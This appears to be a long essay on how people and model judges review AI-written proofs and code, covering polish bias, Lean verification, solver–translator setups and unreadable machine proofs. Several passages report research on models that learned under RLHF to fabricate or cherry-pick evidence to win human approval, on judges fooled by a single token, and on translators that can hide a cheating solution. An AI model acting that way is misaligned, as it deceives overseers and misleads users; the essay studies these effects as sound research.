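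The referees' opinion of the writing could still have influenced their scores for correctness, a halo effect, since the same people judged both. Ruling this out would require some referees to score a rewritten version of the same proof. But any such effect wasn't strong enough to fail those two solutions.

### How much a proof may leave out

Whether a terse proof counts as correct also depends on how much of it the reader is expected to supply. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) has two grading policies that treat the same omission differently. Under its olympiad policy, a solution has a substantial error if it omits a nontrivial argument that the result needs, even when the strategy is clear. Under its policy for First Proof problems, the gap is minor if the solution states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason the route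 fails. By itself, a request for more rigour isn't evidence against the proof.

Solution 8A in the second batch shows how much can depend on this choice. It cited two papers for a claim it relied on, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether to ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected the solution. A grader using the more lenient policy could have called the gap minor, although the irrelevant citation would count against the solution. If someone later proves the claim, 8A's conclusion will be true and its plan workable. The rejection will still have been fair, because the solution left out the hard part of the proof.

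Some evaluations don't force reviewers to call a proof right or wrong. In *RMA* (2026), mathematicians who graded solutions to the first batch could label one "inconclusive" if a gap or ambiguity kept them from judging it with confidence. This separates proofs that reviewers think are wrong from those they couldn't check. Counting both as rejections would overstate how often reviewers reject work for being messy.

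### Correct answers marked wrong

Some correct answers are rejected for reasons unrelated to appearance. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Several of its correct answers were at first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. Appearance probably played little part, since the test scored final answers against those solutions.

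A model judge made a related mistake in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), which compares AI proofs with human ones. The judge reported an error in three AI proofs because they omitted a case involving cubes that a longer human proof covered. Two experts found that the statement being proved didn't require this case and that all three proofs were correct. They also confirmed 26 errors that the judge had reported in other proofs, so most of its reports were right.

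In both studies, the grader treated a human solution as the standard and counted departures from it as mistakes. This could penalize unfamiliar methods even if the grader had no stylistic preferences. Checking the argument itself avoids this problem but takes longer than comparing two answers.

### Code that works but doesn't get merged

Software has far more rejections to study. When someone proposes a change to a program, automated tests check whether the program still works, and the people who maintain it decide separately whether to merge the change. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with maintainers' decisions in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. METR estimated that maintainers would have declined to merge about half of the changes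 that passed the tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how strict or inconsistent such decisions can be. METR's estimate adjusts for this. The agents were from 2024 and 2025, so the share may differ for current ones. The agents also couldn't revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer normally would.

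Some of these refusals were for errors rather than messiness. Maintainers could say that a change failed to do its main job, broke other code, or was of poor quality. The first two are errors that the tests missed, so refusing the change was correct. Only refusals for poor quality could be false rejections, and only if the code works.

Rejecting correct but messy code can be reasonable if the mess would make it harder to maintain. In an earlier study from 2025, METR estimated that changes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed the tests would still take a person 20 to 30 minutes to make ready for merging. Suppose the tidying takes 25 minutes, and leaving the code as it is adds five minutes to every later change. After five changes, the tidying has saved as much time as it took. A maintainer who expects dozens of changes is therefore right to insist on it, but it isn't worth doing for a script that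 will run only once.

Researchers could test whether maintainers reject untidy changes out of bias or judgement by merging some of them and measuring whether they later take longer to modify or cause more faults than tidy ones. If they didn't, the maintainers' standard would be mostly taste. METR's study can't settle this because its maintainers made hypothetical decisions. The answer may also change if AI agents do more of the upkeep, because code that is easy for an agent to modify may not be code that a person finds tidy.

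Proofs need less upkeep than programs because a checked proof stays correct, although others may want to extend it. Messiness is therefore a weaker reason to reject a proof than to reject a change to a program that people will keep editing.

### Assertive answers and hidden errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write more or less assertively, then asked paid annotators to mark the errors. The annotators missed factual errors more often when the answer was assertive, as measured against the researchers' own more careful check.

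A developer who trains a model on such ratings may teach it to exploit this weakness. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Their models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs, and people had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training led people to approve more of the answers but did not make the models better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

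Polish was only part of the reason reviewers accepted errors. On the reading questions, the trained model made up or cherry-picked evidence to build consistent arguments for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read but still passed the simple tests that people wrote for them. A reviewer who distrusts only polished answers will therefore miss errors in messy work.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident that an answer was right, even though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

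These habits could lead reviewers to miss a typical fault in AI-written proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues report that solutions in the second batch tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes calling a key claim standard without justifying it. Solution 8C, the readable one that the editors rejected, had a vague paragraph in place of the crucial step. Solution 5C was presented as complete, but it cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning there can be exceptions, but too few to affect any probability. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble finding this error.

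*Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) suggests that models make such mistakes because training teaches them to produce text that looks like a proof. That fits 8C, but much recent training also rewards correct answers, so imitation can't be the whole explanation.

The First Proof referees caught the errors in 8C and 5C. They were specialists who graded in person over two days, averaging about three solutions each. The people in Wen's experiment had a few minutes, and those in OpenAI's tests of readable solutions had 45 seconds. This difference probably explains much of why false acceptance looks common in some studies and absent in First Proof. But First Proof could easily have missed some errors. A solution would appear in the results as a correct proof if all its referees overlooked an error, and the second batch's results came out less than a week after the refereeing began.

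### When the judge is a model

Developers increasingly use language models to judge answers because experts are slow and expensive. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that models asked to compare a response with the right answer sometimes passed a response that consisted only of a colon or a phrase introducing a step-by-step solution. A person would see at once that the answer was missing. A model trained against such a judge could learn to write the phrase instead of solving the problem.

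Model judges were also too generous with whole proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov et al., 2025), experts and models graded solutions to the 2025 US mathematical olympiad. The models gave up to 20 times as many points as the experts, though the ratio is this large partly because the experts gave hardly any. Current models are much better at mathematics, and some resist deception well, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when a stronger model defended wrong answers.

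A model judge can also compare only the conclusions. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* used this method to grade its own system on the third-batch problems, and makes clear that the grades are not reviews of the proofs. Such a grade hardly depends on the argument's style or its validity.

The judge's grading instructions may also matter. *QEDBench* (2026) compares model judges with PhD-level experts on university mathematics, using one marking scheme based on the course's textbook definitions and another based on what an expert would accept as correct. The same proof could lose marks under the first scheme but not the second if it skips what every expert knows.

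### Feeling clear enough to stop

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen offers an explanation of why people accept polished errors. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need some sign that they have thought about a question enough. Nguyen argues that the feeling of clarity often serves as this sign. When an idea seems to make sense of things, and people find it easy to apply and explain to others, they stop inquiring.

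Trusting a feeling of clarity is usually sensible, because real understanding tends to feel clear. But an idea can feel clear to people who don't understand it, and someone who wants a claim accepted can design it to feel that way. Nguyen compares this to food made to satisfy a craving for sugar and fat without nourishing anyone. His examples include conspiracy theories, which offer a neat explanation for almost everything, and the simple scores used by large institutions, which make complicated values seem easy to compare.

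A polished error is more dangerous than an ordinary mistake because a fluent proof may satisfy reviewers before they reach the step that fails. Once they stop looking, they are unlikely to find the error.

Nguyen's argument doesn't show how often this happens, and it gives no reason to prefer obscure writing. It does predict that reviewers will spend less time on a polished wrong answer than on a rough one with the same mistake, which can be measured. Reviewers can guard against the effect by deciding what to check before they start reading. For AI proofs, any step described as standard would be a good place to start.

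Kostakos (2026) points out in *Ignore the Writing* that a polished paper used to be a sign of months of effort. That gave reviewers a good reason to trust polished writing. Suppose half of all submissions are sound, and that 60% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones are polished. A polished submission then has a 75% chance of being sound, and a rough one has a 33% chance. If AI tools raise both shares to 95%, the chance is 50% whether the submission is polished or rough, so reviewers can no longer use polish to judge soundness.

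Kostakos concludes that reviewers should mostly ignore the writing. He proposes that researchers submit a 1,500-word brief with a machine-verifiable appendix, so that people judge whether the work is worthwhile and models check the evidence. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* instead calls for more human writing, because mathematicians must understand every argument in an AI proof before they can explain it and take responsibility for it.

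The third batch of First Proof casts some doubt on Kostakos's premise, at least in mathematics. In October 2026, even the system that solved the most problems did not reliably produce good exposition. Fluent sentences may take little effort, but putting an argument in a helpful order and explaining its hardest step still takes work. Reviewers who ignored the writing altogether could also miss problems like the undefined term in Solution 7B, which affected what the proof meant.

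### What a clean test would need

A controlled test needs correct and incorrect solutions, each in a neat and a messy version, and reviewers who don't know who or what wrote them. These invented results show why all four combinations are needed.

| Share that reviewers accept | Correct, neat | Correct, messy | Incorrect, neat | Incorrect, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If neatness helps reviewers check | 90% | 75% | 10% | 20% |
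| If neatness only makes work look right | 90% | 75% | 30% | 15% |

Neatness might help reviewers check work, or it might only impress them. Either way, they would reject more of the correct solutions when they are messy, so a study also needs incorrect solutions to distinguish between the two explanations. Reviewers would accept fewer errors in neat work if neatness helps them check, and more if it only impresses them.

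Existing studies supply parts of this design. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compares the quality of proofs already known to be correct, so it covers only the correct half of the table. The experts in *RMA* saw solutions in random order without the systems' names, but they were told not to judge by style or length. That instruction is good practice for grading, but it would hide part of the effect a clean test should measure. OpenAI's 45-second tests included right and wrong solutions in several styles, but the styles came from models at different stages of training, so the content differed too.

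Reviewers in an experiment should not know the source of the work, because experts reasonably use it to decide what to believe. When an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, Persiflage (2026) welcomed the hypothesis as proved in *Initial Thoughts on RH* and looked forward to understanding the proof later. Persiflage doubted a rival proof by a human author, partly because of reports about that author's earlier claims. Neither reaction depended on how well the proofs were written, but in an experiment, such expectations about the source could easily be mistaken for an effect of style.

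The test would also have to be large. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 10% of neat correct proofs and 20% of messy ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 200 judgements of each kind, or 800 to cover neat and messy proofs, both correct and incorrect. It would need more if each reviewer judged several proofs, since some reviewers are stricter than others. The second batch of First Proof had at most 117 referee reports.

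The hardest part is changing a solution's presentation without changing its content. Tidying a flawed proof may lead the rewriter to repair the flaw or make it easier to see, and making a correct proof messier may introduce a mistake. A proof checker such as Lean could confirm the correct solutions, and specialists could confirm that each planted error survived the rewriting. Each reviewer should see only one version of a given solution, and researchers should record how long each review takes, which would also test Nguyen's prediction.

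## Can one system find the answer and another make it understandable?

The model in OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment had to solve each problem and explain it in the same text, which may partly explain why it lost accuracy. One remedy is to let one model, the solver, find the answer in any way that works, and have a second model, the translator, rewrite the solution for a reader. In a small experiment, this recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Mathematicians now do something similar on a much larger scale. A proof checker establishes that a machine-written proof is correct, and people or other models then try to make it readable. Both methods protect the conclusion, but it is harder to make sure that the readable version gives good reasons for it.

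### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee trained a solver on final answers alone and then left it unchanged. A translator read the solver's solution and wrote a new one. Like the prover in OpenAI's game, the translator had two roles. In the faithful role, it had to argue for the solver's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the sneaky role, it had to argue for a wrong answer, and the researchers gave it the right one so that it could avoid that answer without solving the problem. A smaller model, the verifier, learned to distinguish solutions with right answers from those with wrong ones.

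Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. Under the same idealised assumptions as for the original game, they prove that their game is stable exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier accepts every translation of a right answer and rejects every solution with a wrong answer. A translator that changed the solver's answer could always get a higher reward by keeping it.

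The theorem doesn't guarantee correct answers. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to justify the wrong answer, and only the verifier can reject it. Kim and Lee's training reward partly accounts for this. If the solver is wrong, a translation that convinces the verifier more than average loses reward in proportion to how convincing it is.

The solver and translator were both built from the small Llama 2 model that Kim and Lee used for the prover in their version of OpenAI's game, and the problems were again school mathematics. The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, and the translations got 56.9%, a difference of one problem. A single model trained to solve and explain at once got 22.3%. The verifier also became harder to fool. The sneaky translator needed more training to find convincing errors in the second round than in the first.

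The preserved accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the translator's instructions included the solver's final answer and required the translator to end with it. The translator could keep the solver's accuracy by copying that one number, regardless of what the rest of its text said.

### The missing sum

In one of Kim and Lee's sample problems, a librarian lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver multiplied 42 by 3 to get 126, then added 42 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator's much shorter version stated yesterday's 42, calculated today's 126, and gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

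The sneaky translator's version from the same round has almost the same working and gives 126 as the answer. It looks better supported than the correct version, because 126 at least appears in the working. Readers have to go back to the question to see which version is right. The solver's original was easier to check than its translation.

One sample can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a matching answer is a weak test of a translation. Kim and Lee judged from examples that the text became shorter and better structured, as it did in this sample, but they didn't test the translations on people.

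The comparison with the single model is also biased towards separation, because the translator started from a finished solution, while the single model had to write its proof without any private working beforehand. A fairer comparison would use a model that reasons before it writes, as current reasoning models do. The experiment therefore supports separating the two jobs, but it does not show that they need two models. It also does not show whether a translator can explain a solution it could not have found, because the solver and translator were the same size and the problems were easy by current standards.

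### Shortening proofs that a machine has checked

In formal mathematics, a translator's output can be checked much more strictly than by seeing whether the final answer matches. If the translator rewrites a proof in Lean, Lean checks every step of the new version.

Machine-written Lean proofs often need rewriting because developers usually reward the models only for correctness. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one system's Lean solution to the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which runs to 4,357 lines and has 16 times as many characters as the same system's proof in ordinary language.

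ProofOptimizer is a 7-billion-parameter model that shortens such proofs. There was no large collection of long proofs paired with good short ones, so the researchers had the model generate its own training data. It attempted four shorter versions of each of 145,000 machine-written proofs. Lean rejected the invalid ones, and the model trained on the shortest valid version if it was at least a fifth shorter than the original. A second version was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the fraction of the length removed, or zero if the proof no longer worked.

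To shorten a new proof, a simple program first deletes steps that have no effect. The model then proposes 64 shorter versions, and the shortest valid one becomes the starting point for the next round. The researchers ran six rounds on two collections of competition problems, then two more with 1,024 proposals each. They gave the olympiad proofs about ten times as many attempts.

| Proofs | Length before (tokens) | Length after | Average cut per proof |
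|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (school and olympiad problems) | 334 | 75 | 87.9% |
| PutnamBench (undergraduate competition) | 1,468 | 811 | 57.2% |
| Four proofs from the 2025 olympiad | 8,658 to 36,478 | 4,002 to 20,506 | about 50% |

The lengths in the first two rows are averages. Short proofs shrank by a larger percentage than long ones, so the cuts are larger than those averages suggest.

One proof shrank from 1,097 tokens to 76. It shows that the area under the curve x⁴(1 − x)⁴/(1 + x²) between 0 and 1 is 22/7 − π, which means that 22/7 is slightly larger than π. The short version rewrites the fraction as

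x⁶ − 4x⁵ + 5x⁴ − 4x² + 4 − 4/(1 + x²)

and leaves the integration to Lean. A student who knows calculus can finish it by hand. The first five terms give 1/7 − 2/3 + 1 − 4/3 + 4 = 22/7, and the last gives −π.

This kind of simplification can't reduce correctness, because a failed attempt leaves the old proof in place. Its only drawback is the extra computation. It may even help a little, since a model trained on shortened proofs did about 2% better on miniF2F than one trained on the originals.

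But Gu and colleagues measured length, which isn't the same as legibility. Some of the shorter proofs took Lean much longer to check, because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a brute-force search through cases. When they asked for less computation instead of fewer tokens, these slow proofs disappeared. Even the shortest olympiad proof still had about 4,000 tokens.

The mathematician Heather Macbeth doubts that trimming is enough. Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, compared Lean proofs by AI systems with versions that she had cleaned up or rewritten herself. One example is an olympiad problem from 1983, which asks for a proof that a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) is never negative when a, b and c are the sides of a triangle. Her proof starts from the expression

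(a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)² + (b + c − a)(a + b − c)(a − b)² + (c + a − b)(b + c − a)(b − c)²

The proof has one idea, and the software does the algebra. Any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, so every unsquared bracket is positive and the whole expression can't be negative. Multiplying it out gives exactly twice the original expression, so the original can't be negative either.

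Macbeth recommends this style, in which a proof has few steps and each step uses a standard algorithm for a clearly defined task. She says it is hard for people to write but easy for them to read, and she had seen few AI proofs that used it. Gu and colleagues' method works with any measure that a program can calculate, so developers could use it to reward this style if they could define the style precisely. But nobody has a measure of this kind for how well a person will understand a proof.

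### Rewriting a proof in order to check it

Translation can also come before the check. Most proofs are in prose, and some fields of mathematics still lack the formal definitions needed in Lean. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a prose proof as small modules. Each module gives its assumptions, conclusion and reasoning in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct, and a final step determines which objections are serious.

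In one olympiad solution, an early step showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step used this as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which doesn't follow, because the set could contain 2 and −3. A reader can easily miss this mistake in a long proof, but the rewritten version puts the earlier conclusion next to the step that misuses it.

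Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 16 AI proofs from First Proof's second batch, in which referees had found 24 errors. One run of the method found 66% of them, while the same model judging the original text found 54%. About three-quarters of the errors each method reported were real. The difference is about three errors, which is weak evidence on its own, but the method also did better on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. On a set of competition problems, just rewriting the proof helped the model find errors, even when it then judged the whole proof at once.

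Unlike Lean, this method does not guarantee correctness. Even after eight runs, it missed roughly 40% of the known errors in the research papers. The rewriting can also introduce or hide a mistake, so the researchers added an optional step in which a model compares the two versions and repairs any differences.

### Too long for anyone to read

Until recently, formal verification was too slow for most research. A formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's work on the densest way to pack spheres runs to roughly 200,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its Claude models had written in 11 days. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November the company could do the same work in 30 hours. That month the start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result that spans tens of thousands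 of pages and that no single person had fully understood. In the process, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

These projects check arguments that people had already written. In other cases the machine-checked proof comes first and people have to work out what it means, as with OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Lean accepted the proof, but *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the accompanying paper so badly written that it was impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and scattered what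 she needed across many pages.

So Moshkovitz used a model, OpenAI's Astra, to help her understand the proof. She asked what a central component was supposed to guarantee, and Astra put together an answer from claims throughout the paper. A misleading answer could have wasted her time, but the theorem had a Lean certificate, so its correctness didn't depend on Astra's explanation. She still suspects that a proof based on a more natural construction exists.

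In other work, people and a model work together on both finding the answer and explaining it. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) is about quickly finding a way to connect a set of points with close to the shortest total distance. The researchers developed the ideas behind two of its theorems in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra and used the model to improve the writing. They verified the content themselves.

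The Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, made with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean with no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. The Lean community confirmed the proof in a day.

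### Does a proof that nobody understands add anything?

Macbeth's 2025 talk quotes a nightmare that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich described two years earlier, in which an AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines of incomprehensible code and mathematicians spend the rest of their lives trying to understand it. The real proof is 17 times as long as the one he imagined.

In Buzzard's *Discussion* (2025), an online thread about AI-written mathematics, Terence Tao argued that a machine's proof can pass every test and still lack the "penumbra of additional insight" that people gain while looking for a proof. They try several strategies, compare them with earlier work and learn from the failures. Some of what they learn reaches readers through the order of the argument or a better choice of notation. David Bessis, in his book *Mathematica* (2024), treats mathematics mainly as a way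 of developing human intuition, and formal proofs as a means to that end. On this view, a verified proof that nobody understands does not achieve the main purpose of mathematics.

In the same thread, Joseph Myers worried that an AI system could write a thousand tidy proofs based on awkward definitions without anyone noticing that the definitions should change. When people struggle with such definitions, they complain and then improve them.

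Formalising a proof that people already understand also adds little insight. Kevin Buzzard, who had led the effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem by hand, checked Anthropic's version. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he said we learn nothing about mathematics from it. *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, asks what formal proofs add besides certainty.

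However, certainty alone can be very valuable. Number theorists have published many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct proof of the hypothesis would make them unconditional even if nobody could follow it. Many of Moshkovitz's colleagues had doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, and they can now stop looking for a counterexample.

Understanding can also come later. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. MAA's *AI Solves an 80-Year-Old Erdős Problem* notes that people had to clean up the model's output to make the proof accessible. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. This supports both sides, because the unexplained output was a good start and people got more out of it once they understood it. But that proof was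 short enough for a few experts to master quickly, so it is little evidence that people could do the same with 250,000 pages.

Eric Vergo, an engineer in the thread, replied to Tao that AI systems can preserve more of the search than people do, because every failed attempt is text that somebody can store. Tao agreed, citing his experience with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better mathematical constructions. He had found the record of its intermediate attempts more interesting in some ways than the final results. Timothy Chow objected that recording every blind alley can make an argument harder to follow. A person or another system would still have to turn the complete record into an explanation that readers can follow.

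Emily Riehl, whose proposal had started the discussion, would accept an AI-written proof only if it came with both a formal version and an explanation in ordinary language. She suggested that formalising the most delicate steps could let the written version focus on the main ideas. A prose proof normally has to both convince sceptics and teach readers. If sceptics can rely on a Lean file, the prose can leave out routine details that would otherwise obscure those ideas.

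The objections of Tao and Bessis are therefore a good reason to keep working on a proof after Lean has accepted it, but not a reason to doubt the theorem. Somebody still has to explain the proof once the theorem is settled, and nobody yet knows how much of that work mathematicians will choose to do, or how much of it models can do well.

### Proving the wrong statement

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the one people had in mind. Macbeth found an example in miniF2F, one of the collections Gu and colleagues used. In a 1962 olympiad problem, the task is to find all the numbers that satisfy an inequality. The formal version misstates the problem. It also includes the answer and requires only a proof that every solution lies in a certain range, which would still be true if the range were far too wide.

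Long proofs of famous theorems are less exposed to this than one might expect. According to Anthropic, people in the Fermat project wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and the models wrote thousands of intermediate statements. A badly chosen intermediate statement can't make the final theorem false, because Lean checks that everything fits together. As with Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem, a reviewer has to read only the goal and the definitions it uses. For the Riemann hypothesis, those definitions were already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, before Alpöge's proof existed. A research result that needs new definitions requires much more careful reading.

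In Buzzard's thread, Kim Morrison proposed that every AI-written project put its main statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib's definitions. A reviewer could then find and read the statement without opening the rest of the project.

The checker can also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a short bogus proof. The people who verified Alpöge's proof guarded against this by running several independently written checkers.

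### Explanations that don't match

A Lean proof and a written proof of the same result can contain different arguments, though readers may assume they match. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that this happened with OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one, so checking the Lean proof didn't show whether the written one was correct. The missing sum in Kim and Lee's sample is a smaller example of the same problem. In both cases the two versions reach the same conclusion, but nobody has checked that the readable one supports it.

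A clear and valid explanation may still differ from how the model found the answer. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten proofs with Lean versions and a document in which a model reconstructed how each proof was developed. According to Willison (2026), the model based this account on reasoning that OpenAI had not published, so outsiders can't check the account against it.

Whether a reader needs to know how the answer was found depends on what they want it for. Someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true can ignore how the proof was found. A tidy reconstruction could mislead a mathematician who hopes to learn a method of search. It could also mislead an overseer who wants to know whether a model cheated, because a translator can make a suspicious solution look innocent without changing the answer. The overseer therefore needs the original reasoning as well as the translation.

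### Fields without a proof checker

Even in mathematics, formal checking covers only part of what AI systems produce. About a third of the results OpenAI released in October 2026 came with formal proofs. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that some of the others "could have issues". As a compromise, Tao has suggested that authors formalise only the most intricate part of a paper and take earlier results as assumptions. But Rute (2025) warns that each added assumption makes a formal proof twice as hard to trust.

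There is no equivalent of Lean for checking a legal opinion, a medical recommendation or a business plan. Kim and Lee's game doesn't solve this, because the verifier learns from problems with known answers. Without known answers, a developer might reward the translator when readers approve of its explanations. That would recreate the conditions of Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which training made people accept more answers without making the answers better. A separate translator could make the problem worse, since it would be skilled at presentation but unable to tell whether the solver was right.

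A program can still check some parts of such work, for example by confirming that a cited case exists, repeating a calculation or running the code behind a chart. Barkallah and colleagues expect that splitting an argument into explicit assumptions and conclusions would also help in the empirical sciences, though they have tested it only on mathematics. A translator that marked which claims a program had checked and which came from the solver unchecked would at least show reviewers where to spend their time.
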